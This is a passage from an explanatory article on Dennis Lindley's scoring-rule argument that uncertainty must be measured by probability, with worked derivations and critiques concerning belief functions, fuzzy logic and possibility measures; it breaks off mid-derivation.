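# Lindley's scoring-rule argument for the inevitability of probability

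## What question was Lindley trying to answer?

Lindley's scoring-rule argument is a mathematical case for measuring uncertainty by probability rather than by any other system. Dennis Lindley, a British statistician and leading advocate of Bayesian statistics (the school that treats all inference as calculation with probabilities), published it in 1982 as "Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability" in the *International Statistical Review*. He imagined a person who assigns a number to each of several uncertain statements, on any scale the person likes, and receives a penalty for each number once the truth is known. Suppose no other choice of numbers would make the total penalty lower in at least one possible case without making it higher in another. Lindley proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the penalty, a fixed formula then turns the person's numbers into probabilities.

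Almost everyone accepts that probability is a good way to describe uncertainty, but people disagree about whether it is the only good way. The dispute is about how uncertainties combine. "We want to measure uncertainties in order to combine them," Lindley (2000) wrote in *The Philosophy of Statistics*. Someone who gives only a number for the chance of rain doesn't need a rule for combining uncertainties. Someone who also gives numbers for wind, for rain and wind together, and for wind if it rains needs a rule that connects them. Theories of uncertainty use different rules. Probabilities add and multiply, whereas the values in fuzzy logic, a calculus for vague statements, combine by maxima and minima.

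### The rules of probability

A *credence* is the number that a person or other agent attaches to a statement to express uncertainty about it. The word carries no assumption that credences are probabilities. Philosophers use the name *probabilism* for the thesis that rational credences obey the probability rules, of which three are enough here:

- Range: p(A) lies between 0 and 1, and a certain truth gets 1.
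- Complement: p(not-A) = 1 − p(A).
- Product: p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), where "given A" means on the supposition that A is true.

Textbooks usually list an addition rule instead of the complement rule, but it follows from the complement and product rules. "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false, so

p(A or B) = 1 − p(not-A and not-B)
= 1 − p(not-A) × p(not-B given not-A)
= 1 − p(not-A) × [1 − p(B given not-A)]
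= p(A) + p(not-A and B).

We can expand the last term using the same two rules, starting from B: p(not-A and B) = p(B) × [1 − p(A given B)] = p(B) − p(A and B). Hence p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), and when A and B cannot both be true, the final term is zero and the credences add. An argument that establishes the range, complement and product rules therefore also establishes the addition rule, at least for finitely many statements.

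Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, stressed that describing uncertainty by probability means much more than picking numbers between 0 and 1. His example was a geneticist who knows that a plant must turn out red, pink or white. The rules of probability don't fix the numbers the geneticist gives to red and pink, but if those numbers are 0.4 and 0.2, "coloured" (red or pink) must get 0.6. Lindley called a set of uncertainty statements *coherent* when it fits together in this way.

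Why should anyone's credences cohere? An agent who gives credence 0.6 to A, "it will rain tomorrow", and 0.6 to not-A breaks the complement rule, but it is fair to ask what harm that does. Lindley inherited two answers from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

### The first answer: bets

According to *Three Paths to Subjective Probability* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013), Frank Ramsey invented the betting argument and de Finetti made it famous. In the argument, each statement has a ticket that pays 1 unit if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. An agent names a price for each ticket and must be willing either to buy or to sell at that price. An opponent then chooses which tickets are traded and whether the agent buys or sells each one.

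Our agent prices both tickets at 0.6. The opponent sells the agent one of each for a total of 1.2. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. If the agent had priced each ticket at 0.4, the opponent would have bought both for 0.8 and collected 1, and the agent would again have lost 0.2. Only prices that sum to 1 avoid a sure loss. A set of bets like these, each acceptable at the agent's prices but together losing the agent money whatever happens, is called a *Dutch book*.

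Deriving the product rule also requires a conditional bet, which the parties call off, with the price returned, if the condition fails. Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, gives an example in which the agent prices "E and F" at 0.4, F at 0.5, and E given F at 0.4. By the product rule, the first price should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To exploit the gap, the opponent sells the agent a ticket on "E and F" for 0.4, buys a conditional ticket on E given F for 0.4, and buys four-tenths of a ticket on F for 0.2. The agent starts 0.2 ahead. If F is false, the agent must refund the 0.4 for the conditional ticket. If F is true, the agent owes 0.4 on the F ticket, and the other two tickets cancel, since each pays 1 if E is true and nothing otherwise. Either way the agent loses 0.2.

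De Finetti's theorem is that an agent's prices are open to a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability. Nau proved a general version that includes conditional bets from the start.

De Finetti nevertheless came to have misgivings about the set-up. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain the problem in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. An agent who can guess the opponent's opinions has a reason to adjust the prices accordingly, and the prices then no longer reveal the agent's own uncertainty. So de Finetti looked for a test without an opponent.

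### The second answer: penalties

A *scoring rule* is a function f that sets an agent's penalty for assigning the number x to a statement. The penalty is f(x,1) if the statement proves true and f(x,0) if it proves false. De Finetti used the squared error, so f(x,1) = (x − 1)² and f(x,0) = x², and he summed the penalties across statements.

Under this rule, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 gets a penalty of (0.6 − 1)² + 0.6² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the penalty is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The agent could have known this in advance, with no information about the weather.

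One set of credences *dominates* another when it scores no worse in every possible case and better in at least one. A set is *admissible* if no other set dominates it. Here 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6, so 0.6 and 0.6 are inadmissible.

De Finetti's proof that this always happens is geometrical. With two statements, A and not-A, an agent's credences are the coordinates of a point. A perfectly informed agent would be at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false. The total penalty is the squared distance from the agent's point to whichever of these corners matches the truth. Credences that obey the rules lie on the straight segment between the corners. Moving from a point off the segment, such as (0.6, 0.6), to the nearest point on it, here (0.5, 0.5), shortens the distance to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty in this example falls by the squared length of the move,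 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50. A point already on the segment can't be improved in this way, because any move closer to one corner is a move farther from the other. With more statements, the segment becomes a many-dimensional solid with one corner for each possible case, and the same reasoning applies. Schervish and colleagues note that de Finetti's two tests rule out exactly the same sets of credences.

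The squared penalty also removes any strategic reason to misreport a probability. Suppose the agent does have a probability p for A. Its expected penalty for stating x is p(x − 1)² + (1 − p)x², whose derivative in x is 2(x − p), so the minimum is only at x = p. A scoring rule is *proper* if someone with probability p minimises expected penalty by stating p, and *strictly proper* if only p does so. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute error, for example, someone with probability 0.7 does best by stating 1.

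Lindley's argument depends on the difference between properness and domination, which are easy to confuse. Properness concerns an agent who already has a probability and uses it to calculate an expected penalty, so an argument that starts there can hardly persuade somebody who doubts that uncertainty should take the form of probability. Lindley's premise relies on domination, which involves no expectations. An agent needs only arithmetic and a preference for smaller penalties to choose a penalty of 0.50 over one of 0.52 in both cases.

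### Did the squared penalty put the probabilities in?

The weakness of de Finetti's second argument is that it depends on his choice of a squared penalty, and other choices give different results. Suppose that failing to believe a truth is penalized 1.5 times as heavily as believing a falsehood, so that f(x,1) = 1.5(x − 1)² while f(x,0) stays at x². The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 now receives a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 whatever the weather, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. The pair that breaks the complement rule now dominates the pair that obeys it.

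The lopsided penalty is reasonable in several ways. It is smooth, it is zero for full credence in a truth and for zero credence in a falsehood, and it grows as the credence moves away from the right answer. But it is not proper, because someone with probability 0.5 minimises their expected penalty by stating 0.6. One could rule it out by allowing only proper rules, but the definition of "proper" mentions probability, so a critic could fairly object that the argument assumes its conclusion. The philosopher Amirhossein Ajalloeian, who has recently revived Lindley's argument, makes this objection to the standard modern arguments for probabilism, which he says beg the question by requiring strictly proper rules.

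Lindley therefore kept de Finetti's game but replaced the squared penalty with a general one. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, who went on to dispute several of his conclusions, identify this as his main contribution in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (1991). Lindley also let the stated numbers range over scales other than 0 to 1, but he still added up the penalties.

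Leaving the penalty open makes the question a test of probability's rivals, because some other reasonable scoring rule might favour one of them as the squared rule favours probabilities. One rule might favour credences that combine by maxima and minima, as in fuzzy logic. Another might favour confidence levels, the "95%" that statisticians attach to an interval without meaning a probability that the unknown quantity lies in it. A third might favour belief functions, in which the values for a statement and its negation may sum to less than 1. If such rules existed, de Finetti's result would reflect the choice of the squared rule more than the nature of uncertainty, and each school could defend its own calculus by choosing a penalty that favours it.

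### From the Berkeley reports to the 1982 paper

Lindley developed the idea while he was a visiting professor at the Operations Research Center in Berkeley. In a report of May 1980, the text of a talk in Lisbon the month before, he set out de Finetti's argument with the squared penalty and recommended it as lying between the axiomatic and the pragmatic defences of probability. The argument needs few principles, and the score gives the stated number a practical meaning. Nau, in a report from the same centre in March 1981, was already building on a generalisation of scoring rules that he credited to Lindley and dated to 1980. Lindley's own account first appeared as a Berkeley report in 1981, and the journal article followed a year later under the same title.

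The word "inevitability" in that title can have a stronger or a weaker meaning, and Lindley's later writings contain both. In the abstract of *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) calls probability the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and issues the challenge that probability can do better anything the alternative methods can do. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* he declared the rules of fuzzy logic and possibility theory "out". Lindley (2010) still counted the principle that uncertainties must obey the basic rules of probability among the triumphs of the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys.

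Speaking to teachers of statistics, Lindley (1990) first offered the sentence "Probability is the only sensible measure of uncertainty" and then corrected it to "The rules for combining uncertainty statements must be the rules of probability." The key word, he added, was "must". The correction matters because a person can follow the rules of probability without stating probabilities. Bookmakers, for example, quote odds. If two horses in the same race are each at 3 to 1 against, each has a probability of 0.25 of winning. Adding these gives a probability of 0.5 that one or the other wins, which a bookmaker would quote as evens, or 1 to 1.

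In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Lindley (1990) included this allowance in the claim itself, saying that the measure of uncertainty, "or a transform thereof", obeys the rules of probability. He conceded that the result depends on the axioms one starts from. But he thought the case for inevitability was stronger because three separate starting points lead to the same result: Ramsey's and Leonard Savage's axioms for rational decision, de Finetti's scoring rules, and the comparison of uncertain events with a standard such as drawing a ball from an urn. He stated the scoring-rule conclusion most plainly in 2000, when he wrote that any penalty will do, apart from a few that lead to ridiculous results, and that the person who is sure to come out ahead is the one whose numbers are some function of a probability. The function depends on the penalty.

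## How does avoiding dominated scores lead to probability?

Lindley's theorem gives a formula for this function in terms of the slopes of the penalty. To prove it, Lindley changes an agent's credences by tiny amounts and works out when such changes would lower the total penalty in every possible case. If the credences are admissible, no such changes exist, and it follows that the credences, once converted by the formula, must obey the rules of probability.

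### The four assumptions

Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out what Lindley assumes:

- Additive total: the whole penalty is the sum of the penalties on the separate statements.
- Admissibility: a rational agent's credences are admissible on every finite set of statements.
- Fixed ends: one number is the only admissible credence in a statement that is certain to be false, and a larger number is the only admissible credence in a statement that is certain to be true.
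- Smoothness: the agent may state any number in a bounded interval that has both of these ends strictly inside it. The slopes f'(x,1) and f'(x,0) exist and vary continuously with x, and each is zero at no more than one point.

An agent could use −10 for certain falsehood and 10 for certain truth, but rescaling would turn these into 0 and 1, so we can use those values without losing generality.

Because the penalties are added, the effect of moving one credence on the total penalty doesn't depend on the other credences, so the effects of several small moves add up. Other ways of combining penalties can lead to different results.

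The fixed ends and smoothness together determine the signs of the slopes. The penalty on a false statement is lowest at x = 0, and the penalty on a true statement is lowest at x = 1. Between 0 and 1, raising the credence x always increases the penalty if the statement is false and reduces it if the statement is true. Above 1, both penalties rise with x, so an agent with a credence of 1.1 would do better in either case by lowering it a little. The same reasoning rules out credences below 0.

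Lindley's assumptions don't require the scoring rule to be proper, and they don't involve expected score. As Molinari points out, they allow the proper rules that are smooth in Lindley's sense, but also other rules.

### The probability transform

If an agent raises a credence x by a small amount h, the penalty changes by about f'(x,1)h if the statement is true, which is a saving, and by about f'(x,0)h if it is false, which is a cost. Someone who had a probability p for the statement would expect a change of

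[p f'(x,1) + (1 − p) f'(x,0)] h.

This is zero for exactly one value of p, namely

P(x) = f'(x,0) / (f'(x,0) − f'(x,1)).

That is Lindley's *probability transform*. P(x) is the probability at which a small change in x has zero expected effect on the score. It is 0 when x is 0, 1 when x is 1, and between 0 and 1 for credences in between. The expected score helps explain what P(x) means, but Lindley's proof uses only the formula.

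Nau gives the transform a second reading, in terms of bets. Write D(x) for the denominator, f'(x,0) − f'(x,1), which is always positive between 0 and 1. The two slopes are then

f'(x,0) = P(x) D(x) and f'(x,1) = −[1 − P(x)] D(x).

Raising x by h therefore has the same effect on the agent as paying P(x) × D(x)h for a ticket that returns D(x)h if the statement is true. Lowering x has the same effect as selling such a ticket. An agent who is content to stay at x is like a bookmaker who will buy or sell small tickets at a price of P(x) per unit of return.

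For the squared penalty the slopes are 2(x − 1) and 2x, so P(x) = 2x/2 = x. The transform leaves each credence unchanged, and Lindley's theorem reduces to de Finetti's result that the credences themselves must be probabilities. Every proper rule in Lindley's class also gives P(x) = x, because someone with probability x minimizes their expected penalty by stating x, and the slope of the expected penalty is zero there.

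The lopsided penalty, 1.5(x − 1)² for a true statement and x² for a false one, has the transform 2x/(3 − x), which explains why credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A beat 0.5 and 0.5 under it. The transform turns each 0.6 into 0.5, so the first pair becomes probabilities that satisfy the complement rule. It turns each 0.5 into 0.4, so the second pair sums to 0.8 instead of the required 1.

### The complement rule

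Let x be an agent's credence in A and y its credence in not-A. Move x by h and y by k, either of which may be negative. The total penalty changes by about

f'(x,1)h + f'(y,0)k if A is true,
f'(x,0)h + f'(y,1)k if A is false.

Could both changes equal some small negative amount? This is a pair of linear equations in h and k, and it has a solution whenever the determinant

f'(x,1) f'(y,1) − f'(x,0) f'(y,0)

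is not zero. A solution, scaled down far enough for the slopes to be a good guide, would lower the total penalty whether or not A is true. Admissible credences must therefore make the determinant zero. Writing the slopes in terms of P and D turns it into

D(x) D(y) {[1 − P(x)][1 − P(y)] − P(x)P(y)} = D(x) D(y) [1 − P(x) − P(y)].

Neither D(x) nor D(y) is zero, so P(x) + P(y) = 1, which is the complement rule. If A is certain, only one case arises, and the fixed ends give the transformed values 1 and 0 directly.

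Under the squared penalty, credences of 0.6 in an event and 0.6 in its negation are dominated. The penalty's slope at 0.6 is −0.8 for a credence in something true and 1.2 for a credence in something false, so the determinant is 0.64 − 1.44 = −0.8. Lowering both credences by 0.01 should change the total penalty by about 0.008 − 0.012 = −0.004, whether or not the event occurs. The exact change is −0.0038, from 0.52 to 0.5162.

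Goodman and colleagues observe that this reasoning uses only a "weak-local" form of admissibility, because the rival credences that do better in every case can be as close as we like to the agent's own. Someone who doubts that a rational agent must avoid every kind of domination could still accept that it shouldn't pass up a tiny adjustment that is sure to help.

The proof relies on ordinary logic, in which exactly one of A and not-A is true. Molinari considers a logic in which a statement and its negation can both count as true. This adds a third equation but no new unknown, so the determinant argument no longer works. Under the squared penalty, credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A would then be admissible, because lowering both would raise the penalty in the case where both statements are true.

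### The product rule

The product rule relates the credences u in A, v in B given A, and w in "A and B". Lindley penalizes v only if A is true, just as a conditional bet stands only if its condition holds. If A and B are both true, the total penalty is f(u,1) + f(v,1) + f(w,1). If A is true and B is false, it is f(u,1) + f(v,0) + f(w,0). If A is false, it is f(u,0) + f(w,0).

Moving the credences by h, k and m changes these totals by about

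f'(u,1)h + f'(v,1)k + f'(w,1)m,
f'(u,1)h + f'(v,0)k + f'(w,0)m,
f'(u,0)h + f'(w,0)m.

With three equations and three unknowns, the agent can again lower the penalty in every case unless the determinant is zero. In terms of P and D, most of the determinant cancels, leaving

D(u) D(v) D(w) [P(u)P(v) − P(w)].

Hence P(w) = P(u)P(v), which is the product rule.

In Nau's conditional Dutch book, the agent has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B given A, and 0.4 in "A and B", although the product rule requires the last to be 0.2. Under the squared penalty, the totals in the three cases are 0.97, 0.57 and 0.41. Changing the credences to 0.52, 0.45 and 0.35 lowers the total in all three cases, to about 0.955, 0.555 and 0.393.

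These changes in credence correspond to the opponent's bets in the Dutch book. There, the opponent sold the ticket on "A and B", bought the conditional ticket, and bought four-tenths of a ticket on A. Here, the agent lowers its credence in "A and B" by 0.05, raises its credence in B given A by 0.05, and raises its credence in A by four-tenths of that amount. Nau proves that whenever the transformed credences, treated as prices, are open to a Dutch book, the opponent's bets show how to change the credences so that the penalty falls in every case. He therefore derives all the rules of probability at once, whereas Lindley derives them one at a time.

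The penalty for the conditional credence needn't be zero when A is false, since any fixed amount would drop out of the changes. But it mustn't depend on v, and someone with a different idea of what a conditional credence means might object to that. Goodman and colleagues list this treatment of conditional statements among the things that de Finetti and Lindley took for granted, and show how to do without much of it. For two statements that cannot both be true, they apply the determinant argument to A, B and "A or B", and obtain the addition rule without any conditional credences. A critic who rejects the conditional penalty could therefore reject the product rule, but would still have to accept the addition rule.

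The range, complement and product rules together establish Lindley's theorem that if an agent's credences are admissible under a scoring rule that meets his conditions, the numbers P(x) obey the rules of probability.

### The cubic penalty

The credences themselves may still break those rules. Take the penalty |x − truth|³, where "truth" is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Between 0 and 1 the slopes are −3(1 − x)² and 3x², so

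P(x) = x² / [x² + (1 − x)²].

Lindley's geneticist knows that a plant will be red, pink or white. Suppose the three colours are equally likely, so each credence x must transform to 1/3. Then 3x² = x² + (1 − x)², or 2x² = (1 − x)², which gives x = √2 − 1, about 0.414. The three credences sum to about 1.24.

Whichever colour appears, the geneticist's total penalty is 0.586³ + 2 × 0.414³, or about 0.343. Credences of 1/3 each would have given (2/3)³ + 2 × (1/3)³, or about 0.370. So the geneticist's credences, which break the rules of probability, dominate a set that obeys those rules.

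The geneticist's credence in "coloured" (red or pink) must transform to 2/3, so it is about 0.586. Adding the credences in red and pink would give 0.828, so the stated numbers break the addition rule. They still satisfy the complement rule, since 0.586 + 0.414 = 1. That rule always holds under the cubic penalty, because swapping x and 1 − x turns P(x) into 1 − P(x). Checking only pairs of opposites would therefore not reveal that the geneticist's credences aren't ordinary probabilities.

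An exponent of 3 may look like an extreme choice, but a much smaller departure from the squared penalty has the same kind of effect. The philosopher John Norton, in *Scoring rules*, notes that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to undo the original accuracy-based proof that credences must be probabilities. In Lindley's theorem a change of exponent only changes the transform. For any exponent n above 1, it is

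P(x) = xⁿ⁻¹ / [xⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹].

This breaks down at n = 1, where the penalty is the absolute error, |x − truth|, and the formula gives 1/2 for every credence strictly between 0 and 1. The absolute penalty fails Lindley's smoothness condition because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 where the penalty is zero.

Allowing it would have odd consequences. For credences x in A and y in not-A, the totals are 1 − x + y if A is true and 1 + x − y if it is false. These always sum to 2, so no pair of credences between 0 and 1 can dominate another, and an agent could admissibly have a credence of 0.9 in both A and not-A. With three colours, credences of 1/3 each give a total of 4/3, while credences of 0 each give a total of 1. The agent would score better by being certain that the plant will have none of the three colours, although it must have one of them.

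The absolute penalty is also improper, but Lindley's class excludes it for a different reason. Lindley's theorem applies to the cubic penalty, which is improper because someone with a probability of 1/3 minimises their expected penalty by stating 0.414.

### Does a probabilistic transform guarantee admissibility?

So far the argument shows that if credences are admissible, their transforms are probabilities. According to the summary of Lindley's result in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), the converse also holds for a sufficiently regular penalty, so credences are admissible if and only if their transforms are probabilities. The converse needs a condition that is not among the four assumptions, namely that P is increasing, so that a higher credence always stands for a higher probability.

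The proof for unconditional credences goes as follows. Suppose that the transforms are probabilities. Some assignment of probabilities to the possible cases then gives every statement its transformed value. Take one statement, whose value is p. The expected penalty for stating x, calculated with this p, has the slope

p f'(x,1) + (1 − p) f'(x,0) = D(x) [P(x) − p].

If P is increasing, the slope of the expected penalty is negative below the agent's credence and positive above it, so the agent's credence is the unique minimum. This holds for every statement, and penalties add, so any different set of credences would have a higher expected total. But a set that dominated the agent's would have a total penalty at least as low in every possible case, so its expected total could not be higher, and therefore no set dominates the agent's.

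This proof uses expected penalty only to reach a conclusion about admissibility. The agent doesn't have to calculate an expectation or endorse the probabilities used in the proof.

P is often increasing. Nau shows that it increases whenever both penalties are strictly convex, meaning that their slopes keep rising as x rises. As x rises, a small increase in credence then adds more to the penalty if the statement is false and takes less off it if the statement is true, so P(x) goes up. The squared, lopsided and cubic penalties are all strictly convex.

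Nau also constructs a penalty for which P is not increasing:

f(x,0) = x − sin(3πx)/(3π), f(x,1) = f(1 − x, 0).

This is the case k = 1 of what he calls the trigonometric scoring rule. The penalty on a false statement rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, and the penalty on a true one falls all the way, so the rule seems reasonable at first sight. But its transform, P(x) = (1 − cos 3πx)/2, climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/3, drops back to 0 at x = 2/3, and climbs to 1 again at x = 1. The credences 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 therefore all transform to a probability of 1/2.

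Suppose an agent has credences of 1/2 in A and 1/2 in not-A. The transforms are 1/2 and 1/2, as the complement rule requires, and the total penalty is about 1.21 whether or not A is true. Credences of 1/6 and 1/6 also transform to 1/2 and 1/2, but their total penalty is about 0.79 in both cases. The agent's credences are therefore inadmissible, even though they transform to probabilities.

The determinant test misses this because it uses only slopes, and a zero slope can occur at a maximum as well as a minimum. For someone with a probability of 1/2, stating 1/2 under this rule gives the highest expected penalty of any credence from 0 to 1, while stating 1/6 or 5/6 gives the lowest.

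The trigonometric rule meets Nau's conditions but not all of Lindley's, since the slope of f(x,0) is zero at 2/3 as well as at 0. The converse fails even when all of Lindley's conditions hold. Adding 0.05x² to f(x,0) and 0.05(1 − x)² to f(x,1) removes the extra zeros, and if the scale extends very slightly past 0 and 1, the new rule satisfies all his conditions. Credences of 1/2 and 1/2 still transform to 1/2 and 1/2, but their total penalty is about 1.24, compared with 0.82 for 1/6 and 1/6. The converse therefore requires the extra assumption that the transform is increasing. Lindley's claim that probability is inevitable doesn't depend on this assumption, because the step from admissibility to probability holds for these penalties too.

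## Does the argument rule out belief functions, fuzzy logic and imprecise probabilities?

Lindley thought the argument ruled out almost everything except probability. Goodman and colleagues report that he took the theorem to show that belief functions, possibility measures, confidence levels and statements of statistical significance are all inadmissible. He addressed his 1987 challenge to the builders of expert systems, programs that reproduce the reasoning of a specialist such as a doctor, and backed it with examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions. Glenn Shafer, who gave the theory of belief functions its modern form, published *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987) in the same issue of the journal. He described belief functions as using probability "in a looser way" and thought the real challenge was to build systems that could design a probability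 argument.

### Belief functions

To form a belief function, an agent distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of possible outcomes. The belief in a statement is the total weight on the sets in which every outcome makes the statement true. An agent with no evidence about A puts all the weight on the set that contains both possibilities, so A and not-A each have belief 0.

Lindley's argument is strongest against an agent who gives credence 0 to both a statement and its negation, because under every scoring rule Lindley permits, the agent would lower the total penalty by raising both credences slightly. The penalty on the true statement would drop, and the penalty on the false one would hardly change, because its slope is zero at 0. Under the squared penalty, credences of 0 and 0 give a total penalty of 1 whichever statement is true, and credences of 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.82.

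A belief function that represents partial ignorance can fail in the same way. Suppose the geneticist has evidence that the plant is coloured but none about whether it is red or pink, and puts a weight of 0.6 on the set {red, pink} and 0.4 on white. Then "coloured" gets 0.6, while red and pink get 0 each. The transform of 0 is 0 and the transform of 0.6 is positive, so the transformed values violate the addition rule under every permitted scoring rule. With the squared penalty, the total penalty for these three credences is 1.16 if the plant is coloured and 0.36 if it is white. Credences of 0.2 in red, 0.2 in pink and 0.5 in "coloured" get a lower total in both cases, 0.93 and 0.33.

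Goodman and colleagues replied that many other belief functions are admissible. Lindley's theorem requires admissible credences to be a function of a probability, and some belief functions meet that requirement. They call a measure "general admissible" if it is admissible under at least one rule with an increasing transform. This holds exactly when some continuous increasing function h turns the measure into a probability. One such rule gives the two penalties the slopes f'(x,0) = h(x) and f'(x,1) = h(x) − 1, which makes the transform h.

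The square of a probability is an example. Imagine drawing two outcomes independently from a probability Q, and let the random set consist of whatever outcomes appear. Both draws land in A with probability Q(A)², so Q(A)² is the belief in A. For a fair coin, heads gets 1/4, tails gets 1/4, and the remaining weight of 1/2 lies on the set {heads, tails}. The function that recovers the probability is h(x) = √x, and the corresponding rule is

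f(x,0) = (2/3)x^(3/2),
f(x,1) = 1/3 − x + (2/3)x^(3/2).

Whichever way the coin lands, credences of 1/4 and 1/4 receive a total penalty of 0.25, and credences of 1/2 and 1/2 receive about 0.305. Under this rule, the belief function is admissible and dominates the probability.

Goodman and colleagues state the result for every power of 1 or more, but it does not hold for all of them. It holds for whole-number powers, because one can make that many independent draws. With three equally likely colours and a power of 1.5, however, the set of all three would need a weight of about −0.056, and weights cannot be negative.

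Under the scoring rule that makes the pair 1/4 and 1/4 admissible, it is another way of writing 1/2 and 1/2, not a cautious opinion that holds back half the belief. An agent who gives A the value x under this rule must give not-A the value (1 − √x)², and so has no freedom to express ignorance. Goodman and colleagues prove that a measure is not general admissible if it gives two statements the same value and their negations different values, as belief functions often do.

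Belief values can also stop being admissible when an agent combines evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory combines two independent bodies of evidence by multiplying the weights they give to sets of outcomes and assigning each product to the overlap of the two sets. It then discards the products whose sets do not overlap and scales up the rest to sum to 1. If two sources each give the squared belief function for the fair coin, the combination gives 5/14 to heads and 5/14 to tails. Under the same scoring rule, these values incur a penalty of about 0.261, so 1/4 and 1/4 dominate them. A different rule would make the new pair admissible, but an agent with a fixed scoring rule cannot change it after each piece of evidence.

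Lindley's verdict is therefore not true of every belief function, but given his assumptions it is well supported as a verdict on the theory. The theory allows credences that are dominated under every permitted scoring rule, and its method of combination can turn admissible credences into dominated ones. The belief functions that remain admissible are probabilities on another scale.

The last point also limits what a Bayesian can claim, because the scale depends on the rule. Goodman and colleagues prove this for a probability spread so finely that any event can be divided into smaller ones, such as a probability for the position of a pointer on a dial. Unless it is transformed, such a probability is inadmissible under every improper rule with a smooth, increasing transform. It takes every value between 0 and 1, so the addition rule would require P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for all x and y whose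 sum is at most 1, and the only transform that satisfies this is P(x) = x.

### Possibility measures and significance levels

Possibility measures do worse, because the only admissible ones are those that are certain of one outcome. Suppose the geneticist gives red a possibility of 0.9, pink 0.6 and white 0.3. "Red or pink" takes the larger of its two values, 0.9, which is the same as red alone. If an increasing function turned these values into probabilities, "red or pink" and red would have the same probability. Since the probabilities of red and pink must add, pink's would have to be zero. But every permitted rule transforms a value of 0.6 into a positive probability. The same contradiction arises whenever two incompatible statements both have positive possibility.

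Goodman and colleagues accept that taking the maximum is inadmissible, but they approach it through rules that are admissible. Let the value of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, be

(xᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p),

capped at 1. With p = 1 this is ordinary addition, and as p grows it approaches the larger of x and y. For pink and white it gives 0.67 when p = 2 and 0.60006 when p = 10. Each of these rules is addition in disguise, since the p-th powers add, so a suitable scoring rule can make it admissible. Many of the "or" rules in fuzzy logic have this disguised additive form.

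The approximate values converge to the maximum only for statements that exclude the most possible outcome. The underlying probabilities must sum to 1, so the construction gives that outcome whatever probability the others leave over. With p = 10, pink has a probability of about 0.006, white has almost none, and red has about 0.994, so "red or pink" gets a value close to 1 instead of 0.9. As the values for statements that exclude red converge, the agent approaches certainty in red. The theorem also assumes that no outcome has a possibility of 1, whereas possibility measures usually give that value to at least one outcome. The theorem is therefore a weak defence of Zadeh's measure as an expression of open-mindedness.

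Significance levels fail for a similar reason if someone reads them as credences. A two-sided test gives a level of 1 to a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly and positive levels to rival hypotheses that fit less well. These hypotheses are incompatible, but the transforms of their levels sum to more than 1.

A confidence level can fall short of 1 even for a statement that is certain. Suppose an instrument reads either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances, and we take two independent readings. If they differ, we report the midpoint, which must be the true value. If they agree, we subtract 1 and are right half the time. The procedure is right 75% of the time overall, so its confidence level is 75%, even when the readings differ and the answer is certainly right. A statistician can fairly reply that the 75% describes the procedure and was never a credence in the particular answer,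 but then confidence levels don't measure the uncertainty Lindley was concerned with.

### Totals that are not sums

These verdicts assume an additive total, but they also hold for some other totals. Suppose the total is the square root of the sum of the squared penalties. Taking the root doesn't change which totals are larger, so the same credences are dominated as when we add the squared penalties. If the original penalty was the squared error, this is the same as adding fourth-power penalties, and Lindley's theorem applies. More generally, Goodman and colleagues show that the addition rule still holds when the total is an increasing function of a sum of rescaled penalties, although each statement may then need its own transform.

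Under other ways of combining the penalties into a total, undominated credences need have no connection with probability. In their main example, the total is uv + w, where u and v are the squared penalties on two incompatible statements and w is the squared penalty on "one or the other". Suppose the statements are that a plant is red, that it is pink, and that it is coloured, meaning red or pink. Credences of 0, 0 and 1 give a total of 0 if the plant is coloured and 1 if it is white. Any rival that also totals 0 when the plant is coloured must give "coloured" a credence of 1, so its total must be at least 1 when the plant is white. So no rival dominates these credences, although they combine certainty that the plant is coloured with complete disbelief in both colours.

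Credences of 0, 0 and 0 are admissible too. If a transform h obeyed the addition rule, h(0) would equal h(0) + h(0), so h(0) would be zero. h(1) would also equal h(0) + h(0), so it too would be zero, and the agent's certainties would have a probability of 0.

uv + w doesn't seem a sensible measure of overall error, because an agent with no penalty on "pink" incurs none for "red", however wrong that credence is. But the example proves that admissibility alone doesn't lead to probability. The argument also needs some assumption about how penalties combine, and a defender of Lindley must give a reason for it.

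### Statements that are not simply true or false

Lindley's proof of the complement rule fails if there is a third case besides A being true and A being false. Some logics add such a case, either to handle paradoxes, where a statement may seem both true and false, or to allow for statements that are neither.

Molinari repairs the argument by replacing the complement rule. Treat a statement that is both true and false as having the truth value 1, since an ideal agent would believe it. The truth values of A and B then settle those of "A and B" and "A or B", even though the value of A does not settle that of not-A. Two statements that can each be true, false or both give nine combinations, but only four distinct patterns of truth values. Moving the credences in A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" therefore produces four equations in four unknowns. The determinant must again be zero, and the result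 is

P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B),

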